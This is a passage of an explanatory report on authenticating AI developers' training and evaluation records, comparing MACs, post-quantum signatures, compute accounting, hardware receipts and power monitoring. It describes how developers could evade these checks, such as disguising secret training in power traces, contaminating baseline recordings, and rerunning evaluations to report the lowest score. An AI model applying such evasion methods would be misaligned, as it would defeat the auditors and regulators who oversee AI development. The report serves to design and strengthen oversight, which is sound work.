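Digital signatures would do the job better for most AI logs. The developer has to attach either a MAC tag or a signature to each checkpoint to show where it came from, and anyone with the matching public key can use a signature to confirm that origin. Tags are smaller and faster to make, but size and speed are unimportant when checkpoints are hourly. Tags also don't depend on the mathematics that quantum computers threaten, though signatures built from hash functions remove most of that concern.

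### Who can check, and what must they trust?

Suppose the developer signs each day's checkpoint with a private key and publishes the public key. In September, the auditor, the regulator, a court-appointed expert or a journalist can check the signature for day 41 on an ordinary laptop, without an HSM.

With digital signatures, the auditor never holds a secret key, so much of the argument about the auditor's HSM no longer applies. The court does not need a copy of the secret key either.

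The auditor must know that the public key belongs to the developer. The developer could register it with the regulator and give it to every witness before training starts. They can compare copies over an open telephone line, since it does not matter who overhears.

Signatures still depend on how well the developer guards its private key. A developer that regretted its day 41 record could claim that somebody had stolen the key or broken into its logging server. As with a MAC key, it could even leak the key to make the claim more convincing.

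Timely checkpoints make this excuse much weaker. If the auditor received the signed checkpoint for day 41 on 10 February, a theft in June cannot explain it. The developer could say that the theft happened before 10 February, but it would then have to explain why nobody noticed the false record while it sent 49 more checkpoints covering that record by the end of March. The excuse would be more plausible if the signed record matched no checkpoint and the regulator first produced it in September.

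A verify-only MAC key leaves the developer with the same excuse and adds several about the auditor's HSM.

The trick of making two records share one tag has a counterpart in signatures. Some software for Ed25519, a popular signature method, accepts specially constructed public keys under which one signature fits many different records. The auditor should use software that rejects such keys.

### Counting the keys

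Suppose six developers each report to ten auditors. They could create a separate MAC key for every developer-auditor pair, or each developer could create one MAC key and put a verify-only copy in every auditor's HSM. With signatures, each developer needs one key pair.

| | A MAC key for every pair | One MAC key per developer | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different keys | 60 | 6 | 6 key pairs |
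| Secret copies held by auditors | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Tags or signatures on each checkpoint | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| HSMs that hold a secret for developer A | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Work to add an eleventh auditor | 6 new keys | 6 new secret copies | Send 6 public keys |

Separate keys limit the damage from a leak. A thief who opened one auditor's HSM could forge tags that this auditor would accept, but not the other nine that should accompany them.

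Copying one key to all ten auditors saves nine tags per checkpoint. But anyone who extracted that key from a single HSM could forge developer A's records for all ten auditors. Each auditor's HSM also holds the other five developers' keys, so one break-in would put every developer's records in doubt.

If each HSM had a 1% chance of leaking its keys in a given year, and the risks were independent, developer A's replicated MAC key would have about a 10.5% chance of leaking from at least one of its 11 locations. A signing key in a single HSM would have a 1% chance. The auditors can copy the public key without adding to the risk.

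### What do signatures cost?

Signatures take more space than tags, and the newest ones take much more. Ed25519 is a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. ML-DSA is NIST's main signature standard for resisting quantum computers, and SLH-DSA is a slower alternative built entirely from hash functions. A signature from ML-DSA-44, one version of ML-DSA, takes 2,420 bytes, according to Regenscheid's (2026) slides for NIST.

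The table shows the storage needed for a log of a million records a day.

| Method | Bytes each | Every record, per day | Every record, per year | 24 hourly checkpoints, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256 | 32 | 32 MB | 11.7 GB | 768 bytes |
| Ed25519 | 64 | 64 MB | 23.4 GB | 1.5 kB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 2.42 GB | 883 GB | 58 kB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | 7.86 GB | 2.87 TB | 189 kB |

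If the developer protects every record separately, MACs have a clear advantage in storage space. With 512-byte entries like those in the *Agent Flight Recorder*, ML-DSA signatures would take up nearly five times as much space as the log. Even so, a company with 50,000 accelerators could easily afford to store 883 gigabytes of signatures a year. Storage becomes a more serious problem if the company logs a reading from every accelerator every second. That makes 4.32 billion readings a day, which would need 138 gigabytes of HMAC tags or 10.5 terabytes of ML-DSA signatures.

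SLH-DSA-128s signatures are also slow to produce. Each takes roughly two million hash computations, or about a fifth of a second on a processor core that computes ten million hashes a second. At that rate, signing a million records a day would keep more than two cores busy all the time.

The developer can avoid nearly all of this by signing only the checkpoints. Twenty-four ML-DSA-44 signatures a day take up 24 × 2,420 = 58,080 bytes, around 550 times less than an HMAC tag on every record. The 24 SLH-DSA signatures would take about five seconds to compute. To check a single record from a 90-day log of 90 million, the auditor would need one signed checkpoint and an inclusion proof of at most 27 hashes (864 bytes).

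A developer could instead put HMAC tags on its checkpoints, which would take 768 bytes a day and save only 57 kilobytes a day compared with signatures. An auditor seems to have little reason to accept weaker evidence for so small a saving. MACs still perform better for the billions of readings that machines exchange inside the company.

With hourly signing, the developer can still rewrite up to an hour's records, about 42,000 in this example. If that is too many, it could sign every minute, and the ML-DSA-44 signatures would take up 3.5 megabytes a day.

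### The best case for MACs

The better argument for MACs is that they may stay secure for longer. An Ed25519 public key comes from multiplying a point on a curve by a secret number, which is easy to do but very hard for ordinary computers to reverse. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could reverse it, recover the private key and sign anything in the developer's name. RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, has the same weakness.

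HMAC has no such structure to exploit. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, speeds up guessing and would find a 256-bit key in about 2^128 steps. That is far out of reach, and the steps are hard to divide among many machines. In *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*, a guide for software developers, Valsorda (2026) concludes that Grover's algorithm does not matter in practice and recommends HMAC-SHA-256. Regenscheid's slides list RSA and both common kinds of elliptic-curve signature as vulnerable to quantum computers, while NIST continues to approve secret-key methods with at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers.

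Verify-only keys keep only part of this advantage, because the HSM also relies on signatures. Manufacturers usually sign the firmware, and the attestation that a key may only verify is also a signature. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that someone who could forge signatures could sign a software update. An auditor with that ability might install firmware that ignored the restriction and then create tags in the developer's name without breaking HMAC itself.

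### What happened in November and December 2026?

On 30 November, the AI developer Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems involving structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a structured one has extra symmetry that makes calculations faster. The attack was relevant to ML-DSA, the standard meant to replace Ed25519 and RSA, because ML-DSA uses structured lattices.

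The lattice attack does not break ML-DSA. It takes about n^(poly(k) × log n) steps, where n is the size of each structured part, k is the number of parts, and poly(k) is some power of k. It beats older attacks only when n is enormous, but ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and adds parts to reach higher security levels. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, estimates that attacking ML-DSA-44 would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise found no practical attack, but thought cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standards. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, although an improvement might not make it practical.

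On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced the more worrying news that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice paper (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms.

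On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms either, but they now plan to replace their own systems sooner, in the first half of 2027.

Outsiders suspect a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography. NSA guidance tells operators to look for several methods, including the family that contains Ed25519 and every elliptic curve except two larger ones. Valsorda, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), inferred that Ed25519 and P-256, another widely used curve, were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. Schneier, in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but cautioned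 that cryptographers call any method broken if it is weaker than expected. A break in this sense does not necessarily let anyone forge a signature today.

Hurst was less sure. The NSA had already recommended the larger curve P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA in earlier guidance, so it might have repeated the list without a new attack prompting it. Matishak and Martin (2026) also note in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken or weakened.

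The evidence therefore does not show that Ed25519 is unsafe, but a developer choosing a signature method for a new log has little reason to risk using it. The secrecy is also a problem, because a judge could not easily find out how hard a forgery would be. A developer that wanted to disown an Ed25519 signature could now cite an official warning as well as the possibility that its key was stolen.

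For a new log, ML-DSA is a better choice. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. CIRG advises using the highest security level an application can support. For ML-DSA, that would mean roughly 110 kilobytes a day for the 24 checkpoints. Schneier fairly objects that post-quantum methods are newer and less studied, so AI might find more flaws in them.

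### Signatures that have to last for years

A dispute over a 2027 training run might reach a court in 2032, and Ed25519 may be obsolete by then. A US executive order of June 2026 set a 2031 deadline for moving high-value systems to post-quantum signatures, according to Matishak and Martin. NIST's proposed timetable in March would have deprecated the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallowed them after 2035. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says NIST now plans to publish a faster timetable.

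Once forgery becomes practical, a valid signature no longer shows who made it. Somebody in 2032 could work out the developer's old private key, write a false record for 10 February 2027 and sign it. A mathematical break therefore does the same damage as a stolen key, but it affects every developer who uses the method and can happen without an intrusion to investigate.

An old signature remains good evidence if someone can show that it existed before forgery was possible. If three witnesses kept the signed checkpoint from 10 February, auditors could still conclude that only the developer could have signed it, even if someone later broke the signature scheme. Encryption lacks this protection, because an eavesdropper who stored a message in 2027 can read it once the encryption is broken.

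The parties can also renew the evidence before the old signature method becomes unsafe. A witness could gather all 90 signed checkpoints into a Merkle tree, add the date and sign the root with a newer method. With SLH-DSA-128s, the new signature would take 7,856 bytes. The developer should sign as well, but the witness's signature matters more if the developer later becomes uncooperative. Renewing after the old method is broken would be too late, because the tree might then contain forgeries.

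The auditor must also stop accepting new signatures made with the old method. Hurst describes the equivalent problem for websites, where adding a new trusted key does not protect anyone who still trusts the old one. For a log, the simplest rule would be for the auditor to accept an Ed25519 signature only if a witness had recorded it before a cut-off date.

### Signatures made from hashes

Hash-based signatures are the best reply to the case for MACs. Their security depends on a hash function rather than on elliptic curves, factoring or lattices, and HMAC and the log's Merkle tree already depend on a hash function.

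The simplest design, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, works like this:

1. The developer makes 256 pairs of random 32-byte numbers and keeps them secret.
2. It hashes all 512 numbers and publishes the hashes as its public key.
3. To sign a checkpoint, it computes the checkpoint's SHA-256 hash, which has 256 bits.
4. For each bit, it reveals one number from the matching pair. It reveals the first number if the bit is 0 and the second if the bit is 1.
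5. The auditor hashes the revealed numbers and compares them with the public key.

To sign a different checkpoint, a forger would need some of the numbers the developer did not reveal, and would have to run the hash function backwards to find them. The signature takes 256 × 32 = 8,192 bytes. The developer can use each set of numbers only once, because a second signature would reveal both numbers in about half the pairs and let a forger mix them.

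A Merkle tree solves this by putting many one-time keys under a single root, which becomes the public key. The signer must still track which keys it has used. If the developer restored its HSM from an old backup, the HSM might reuse a key, which would help a forger and give the developer another excuse to disown its signatures. SLH-DSA avoids this by arranging trees in layers and choosing among so many keys that the signer doesn't need to track which ones it has used.

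NIST published SLH-DSA as a standard in August 2024. In April 2026, it issued a draft adding versions whose signatures are smaller because each key makes only a limited number of them. These versions would suit a log signed every hour, which needs only 8,760 signatures a year.

SLH-DSA protects against quantum computers nearly as well as HMAC does, and anyone can verify its signatures. MACs are still smaller and faster, but the difference matters little at 24 signatures a day.

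### TESLA as a middle way

TESLA, the scheme that releases each MAC key after a delay, lets anyone check the tags without public-key cryptography. In a simplified version for the training log, the developer would hash a random key K₉₀ repeatedly to get K₈₉, K₈₈ and so on down to K₀. The developer would then register K₀ with the auditor and the witnesses on 31 December.

Once the developer published K₄₁, the key for 10 February, anyone could hash it 41 times, confirm that the result was K₀, and check that day's tag. The tags and keys for the whole run would take 5,760 bytes.

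Auditors don't need an HSM, but a checkpoint's value as evidence depends on whether it arrived before the key was released. After the release, a dishonest witness could tag a false checkpoint and lie about when it arrived, so a judge would want several independent witnesses. A digital signature would prevent a witness from forging the checkpoint, though not from lying about the date.

TESLA makes most sense for a live feed. If ten auditors received readings from a data centre every second, one 32-byte tag on each message would serve all ten. Separate MAC keys would require ten tags per message, and an ML-DSA-44 signature would be 75 times as large as a single tag. A log that produces one checkpoint an hour does not need to save this space.

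### A combined design

The developer does not have to choose one method for everything. A sensible division of labour would be:

1. Machines inside the company tag their readings with HMAC, and the archive checks the tags on arrival.
2. The archive adds each accepted record to a Merkle tree, exactly as it stores it.
3. Every hour, the developer's HSM signs a checkpoint with ML-DSA-44. Once a day, it also signs one with SLH-DSA-128s.
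4. The developer sends the checkpoints to the auditors and witnesses, who record when they arrive.
5. If the parties want extra protection, the developer adds an HMAC tag to the daily checkpoint for each auditor that has a verify-only key.

The second step follows Valsorda's HMAC advice to authenticate a fixed string of bytes rather than something that software has to rebuild later. Two programs can write the same record with different spacing, and an honest record would then fail the check.

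The signatures would take about 66 kilobytes a day, and tags for ten auditors would add 320 bytes. The 90-day run would need about six megabytes.

Using two signature methods fits CIRG's advice to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. The auditor must require both signatures on the daily checkpoint to be valid, because if either one were enough, a forger would only have to break the weaker method. The parties should also agree in advance how to replace a method that fails. The NCSC's chief technical officer has called for this kind of flexibility, according to *Cryptographic agility* (NCSC, 2026).

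Once SLH-DSA is in place, the verify-only tag adds little protection against advances in cryptanalysis, because a flaw in SHA-256 serious enough to break SLH-DSA would probably damage the Merkle tree too. The tag helps more against key theft, provided that the developer keeps the MAC key in a different HSM under different staff, because a thief would then have to get past the protections on both keys.

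A verify-only HMAC tag could also be useful during the transition to post-quantum signatures. Ryan found that software libraries were only beginning to support ML-DSA, and some developers may have HSMs that cannot make post-quantum signatures yet. Until it can replace that hardware, such a developer could sign its checkpoints with 3,072-bit RSA or P-384, which Valsorda considers acceptable stopgaps, and add the HMAC tag.

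## Can authenticated records show how much compute was used?

A valid tag on a false record proves only who made the record. Suppose the example developer records 32,000 accelerators every evening when 50,000 ran. Its official total of compute (the amount of calculation) would be 9.95×10^25 operations, just under the legal threshold of 10^26, and every tag and checkpoint would still be valid. Evidence of the true total has to come from outside the log.

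### Wrong records and missing records

A wrong record misstates something about work that ran, such as the number of chips or the purpose. A missing record is one that the developer never wrote. (Checkpoints expose records that a developer deletes later, but they cannot expose these.)

The auditor can test a wrong record, for example by repeating some of the work it describes. If a record is missing, there is nothing to test, so the auditor needs an independent figure for total compute and has to check whether the records add up to less.

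*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's AI projects, describes three separate checks. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work ran as described, that known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has hidden a data centre. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so doing one very well does not make up for neglecting another.

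### Who should hold the generating key?

In the example so far, the developer holds the generating key. Other parties could hold it for records of compute use, which would change what a valid tag means.

| Holder of the generating key | What a valid tag shows | How a false total could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's logging software | The developer reported this figure | The developer writes a false figure |
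| The cloud provider | The provider supplied this many chip-hours | The provider colludes, or the developer uses other chips elsewhere |
| The data-centre operator | The operator measured this much equipment running | The operator colludes, or is the developer |
| A device attached to the chips | The device took this reading | Somebody tampers with the device, or runs chips that have none |

Moving the key away from the developer helps only if the new holder has its own source of information. A cloud provider usually does, because it charges by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals to make cloud providers record-keepers and verifiers for this reason. The provider knows how many chips its customer rented, but not necessarily what the customer ran on them.

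In the *AIBoMGen* (2026) prototype, an engineer submits a training job to a platform, which runs the job and signs a list of what went into the model. The platform holds the signing key, so the engineer cannot write the record. The prototype handles only fairly simple models that classify or predict from tables and images.

A cloud provider's tag does not show that the developer agreed with the figure. A regulator who wants to hold the developer to its own statement should ask both companies to tag their own records of the same hours under separate keys, so that neither could forge the other's records. The auditor would hold verify-only copies of both keys and compare the two sets of records.

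A developer that owns its data centre is also the operator, so an operator's key would add nothing. The remaining option is a device attached to the chips, which helps only if its readings don't pass through the developer's software. AI chips already report their own power use, temperature and clock speed. But *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that the operator's software reads those figures, so the operator could invent them or replay readings from an innocent job. The tags on those false readings would be valid even if the key were well guarded.

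### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues describe compute accounting, a way to look for missing records. The auditor first establishes how many chips exist and how long they were available. The developer must then account for nearly all of those chip-hours. If it can, too few unaccounted chip-hours remain for a large secret project.

Suppose the example developer's records cover 96 million chip-hours:

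- 50,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 108 million chip-hours available
- 108 million − 96 million = 12 million chip-hours unexplained
- 12 million × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 operations per second ≈ 1.7×10^25 operations

The gap equals ten days of work by the whole cluster, or about a sixth of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer could not have used it to train a second model above that threshold, but could have trained one above 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, according to Ansari.

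The same calculation exposes the developer that wrote 32,000 chips in every record. Those records would account for only 69 million chip-hours, leaving 39 million unexplained. To hide the size of its training run, the developer would also have to invent a harmless use for the other chips.

A gap may have an innocent cause, such as a chip failure, a job restart or scheduled maintenance. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so readings from electricity meters on the servers could support or undermine the developer's explanation.

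The method depends on an independent count of the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but the developer or its government has to let the inspectors in.

Turning chip-hours into operations is harder. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may achieve anything from below 1% to around 90% of its peak rate, depending on the work and the engineering. One of their methods assumes that the developer used its chips efficiently:

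chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The result is sensitive to the assumed percentage of the peak rate that the chips achieve. Suppose the example's chips have the same peak rate as Nvidia's H100. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives that rate as 989 trillion operations per second. The developer's 96 million chip-hours then produce 1.38×10^26 operations, at about 40% of the peak rate. An auditor who believes good engineers could reach 50% would calculate that this work needed only 78 million chip-hours. The unexplained part would rise from 12 million to 30 million chip-hours, enough for 5.4×10^25 operations at 50% of the peak rate, even though the developer kept honest records.

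Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what is achievable in practice, and perhaps giving the developer technical help to reach it. They accept that the margins of error may still be large. Compute accounting is therefore better at ruling out a second project of similar size than at detecting a small one.

### Re-running parts of the training

Accounting also depends on the declared work being real, since a developer could fill any gap with a fictitious project. The auditor can test this by repeating some of the work. Baker and colleagues trace the idea to a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues on "proof-of-learning" and to Shavit's 2023 paper on verifying rules for large training runs. In the training log, it could work like this:

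1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between.
2. It puts a hash of each saved copy in the log, so it cannot prepare convenient copies later.
3. The auditor picks some intervals at random.
4. For each one, the auditor loads the earlier copy, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the later copy.

An auditor could catch the developer that recorded 32,000 instead of 50,000 by re-running a single hour. The auditor would count about 7.2×10^22 operations in that hour, while the recorded figure would imply 4.6×10^22.

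If a share p of the intervals is false, k random checks find at least one false interval with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When 1% are false, 300 checks give the auditor a 95% chance of finding one. If the developer saves a copy of the model every hour, those checks would use 15 million chip-hours, or 14% of the whole run. With a copy every minute, they would use only 250,000 chip-hours, because the number of checks needed depends on the share of false intervals and not on their length. The developer would then have to store about 130,000 copies.

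The auditor's result may not exactly match the developer's, even if the developer is honest. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training without repeating all of it, explains that exact replay is difficult in software built for speed, and that forcing it can raise costs or change the training. The auditor therefore has to accept near matches, which could let a dishonest developer hide some cheating. Baker and colleagues report that random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating in some experiments, but these experiments were limited.

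*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes another system, in which matching hashes show that nobody has changed the stored values, while re-running a selected part of the calculation shows whether it was right. The system saves values at the boundaries between blocks of a model's layers, so a customer can check one block for a few steps without repeating the whole calculation. It is meant mainly for companies that fine-tune models for customers, a much smaller job than training a frontier model.

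A determined developer could also fake work that survives re-running. Baker and colleagues list several tricks:

- joining pieces of different training runs, with only a few false intervals at the joins;
- writing "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data file;
- padding the code with useless operations that the developer never ran;
- declaring the same job more than once.

They suggest countermeasures for each trick. The auditor could require a random starting point and a random data order, look for sudden jumps between saved copies of the model, and check that each copy has memorised the data it should have just been trained on. Software or another AI model could inspect the code, and the auditor could search for duplicate jobs. Researchers have tested a few of these measures, but nobody has shown that together they stop every trick.

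Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because the model often generates its own training data as it goes, so nobody can shuffle the data beforehand. As reinforcement learning makes up more of total training, re-running will need other safeguards.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace re-running. It would let the developer prove mathematically that it had done the calculation without revealing the model. *OVIG* says current proofs of this kind require too much computation for routine use in large-scale training.

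### Receipts from the hardware

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a device to AI chips that would record how people used them. The design, known as FlexHEG, would work roughly like this:

1. A tamper-proof case encloses the AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor".
2. Data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way to and from the AI chip.
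3. The guarantee processor signs statements about the chip's work with a private key that stays in the case.
4. Many devices combine their statements into one, for example that a model's training took fewer than 10^26 operations.
5. If somebody tries to open the case, the device erases its key.

The combined statement need not reveal the exact total or anything else about the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, adds that the devices could prevent double counting and record hashes of the training data.

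If each chip in the example produced one receipt an hour, the run would generate 108 million receipts. HMAC tags for them would take up 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 261 gigabytes for ML-DSA-44 signatures. But if each device had its own HMAC key, every auditor's HSM would need verify-only copies of 50,000 keys. The FlexHEG design uses signatures instead.

A developer might withhold inconvenient receipts. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip securely count the receipts it issues and report the count, so that an auditor can tell if any are missing. The count doesn't cover chips without the device, so the auditor still has to know how many chips exist.

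Petrie and colleagues believe some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to be less secure and support only simpler rules. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A simpler idea is further along, since Baker and colleagues report that developers have already released limited open-source software that uses security features built into chips to certify how a model was trained.

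Such features have a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the technology it and AMD use to protect confidential calculations and verify hardware. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever researchers had got hold of an HSM, they had broken its guarantees. This is only one expert's experience, but it is a warning about verify-only keys as well as hardware receipts.

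Baker and colleagues reply that a separate device is easier to secure than an AI chip, because its designers can put security before speed and because it can be replaced if it fails. By contrast, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does not need a device trusted by both the developer and the auditor. Its equipment would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. An optical splitter would send each hash to both parties at practically the same time, so both could record when it arrived. The auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hash in a secure facility.

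This arrangement needs no generating key for the hashes, because the auditor receives them directly. It would not reveal a hidden training run as it happened, but it would make it hard for the developer to get the finished model out of the building unnoticed. The arrangement is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

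### What can power measurements show?

Auditors can add electricity meters to existing data centres, but energy use is a poor guide to the number of operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, to measure how much work an operator could hide from a perfect meter.

The energy that one operation uses depends partly on the numbers involved. On the A100, 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An operator could therefore run its declared work with cheap numbers, let the auditor assume expensive ones, and spend the difference on hidden work. If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, the hidden work is at most the smaller of:

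- h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26
- 2 × (1 − h)

The first limit comes from energy. The cheapest hidden operations used 0.51 picojoules, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power an idle chip draws. The second limit comes from time, since hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The 2 is there because hidden 8-bit operations can run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones.

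The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16, so the auditor cannot rule out hidden operations equal to 116% of the chip's normal capacity. That is a theoretical ceiling, but in tests Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% while using the same total energy as an honest run.

The ceiling falls to 5.9% if the auditor can re-run the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and makes several favourable assumptions about the hidden work. If the A100 result carried over to the example's 50,000 chips, 5.9% of their peak capacity over 90 days would be 2.3×10^25 operations, still more than the unexplained gap of 1.7×10^25.

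The pattern of power use over time is more informative. It can help reveal when a developer mislabels its work, for example by describing secret training as answering customers' questions. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded its power use as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered.

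They then tried four ways of disguising training, testing each against software prepared for the other three. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth, which mixed small updates to the model with ordinary use, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a test for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would get less training out of any unexplained chip-hours.

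*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learned what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

But the operator could spoil the test by secretly training while the auditor recorded the "honest" examples. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level completely hid one kind of secret run, and caused no false alarms that might have warned the auditor. The recording session therefore needs witnesses, as a key ceremony does.

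Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers a whole data centre, but with simulated power readings. Baker and colleagues also caution that to account fully for a data centre's work, an auditor has to match the readings to particular declared jobs, not just recognise training.

### Limiting the connections between chips

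An auditor could also accept some unexplained chip-hours and limit what the developer can do with them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This would hinder large training runs, which need chips to exchange a great deal of data, but would still let the chips answer questions in text, which sends little data out of each group.

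In the example, one such group could perform about 4×10^23 operations in 90 days, or 0.4% of the American threshold. The auditor could inspect the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

The limit would have to be strict, because developers can train a model at several sites that exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall concludes that a draft treaty capping the connections of unregistered clusters at 25 gigabits a second would do little to stop anyone except those using the smallest sites. A data centre with slower connections could not do large-scale training even for legitimate purposes, so the measure suits data centres that only serve customers.

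### Hidden sites and trade secrets

None of these measurements cover a data centre that the auditor does not know about. Because few companies make the chips, Scher and Thiergart would track them from the factory and rely less on searching for buildings. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to find.

Parshall studied whether electricity records could fill that gap in the United States. A site with only 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as roughly 20 homes. It would stand out from most businesses if it had its own meter, because most businesses use much less power after closing time. It would not be directly detectable if it were behind the meter of a factory or another large customer.

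Inspectors would then have to visit places that could be hiding computing hardware. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take about as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors make, roughly 30,000 a year. Fewer places could hide a larger computing site. A single site able to perform 10^27 operations in two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only around fifty industrial sites in the country use enough power to conceal it.

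Developers object that auditors might learn or leak their secrets. Re-running a training segment requires the model's weights, code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable property. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a small computing facility that both sides guard. The auditor would supply and secure the machines, and the developer would control what left the building, perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order" and say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

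Until then, auditors can interview the people who run the machines. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes alongside technical checks, partly because falsifying a large project's records may require many accomplices. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Future projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

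## Can authenticated records show that an evaluation was run as reported?

Authenticated records can show which model, test and settings a developer says produced a score. They can also stop a developer from hiding its other attempts if it registers each one with an outsider before starting. No tag or signature can show that the test was good or that the model performed as well as it could.

Evaluations usually take far less compute to repeat than training runs. Suppose the example developer tests its finished model in April on 100 questions about a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 10,000 tokens per question, the test takes about 2×10^17 operations, roughly a billionth of the training run. An auditor could repeat the test, but the developer could also rerun it in private until it got a score it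 liked.

### What the record has to contain

The tag should cover the score and everything that could have changed it. A developer might want a low score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review of AI testing, notes that developers may understate a model's abilities in order to avoid safety regulation. The table lists what such a developer could do if the record left something out.

| Item | What the developer could do without it |
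|---|---|
| Hash of the model's weights | Test an older or weaker model |
| Test set and version | Drop the questions that the model answers well |
| Prompts and tools | Give confusing instructions or withhold a useful tool |
| Sampling settings | Cut answers short, or allow one try instead of ten |
| Raw outputs | Mark correct answers as wrong and leave nothing to re-mark |
| Grader | Switch to a stricter marking rule |
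| Score | Choose later between several ways of averaging the marks |

Sampling settings control how the model picks each token, including how much randomness it uses. If the grader is another AI model, the record must also include that model's version, prompt and outputs. If the tested model uses tools, the record must include what they returned.

Kao's design hashes each item separately and signs the list of hashes. For the seven items above, the list would take 224 bytes, however long the outputs were. The developer could then publish the score and show its prompts only to the auditor. As with the training records, the developer should add a secret random number to short items before hashing them.

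Published results rarely include this much. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had reported comparable results, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%.

### Ten attempts, one score

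Suppose the model has an even chance of passing each question, so its true pass rate is 50%. Its score on 100 questions will vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 points. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score, that score will on average be:

50 − 1.54 × 5 ≈ 42%

The 1.54 is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the mean and the lowest of ten draws from a bell curve. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same calculation to developers who publish only their best score.

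The record of the lowest run is entirely genuine. Its tag is valid, and an auditor who re-marks the answers will also get 42%. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 45% or more, repeating the test gives it a good chance of avoiding them:

| Runs | Average lowest score | Chance that at least one run scores below 45% |
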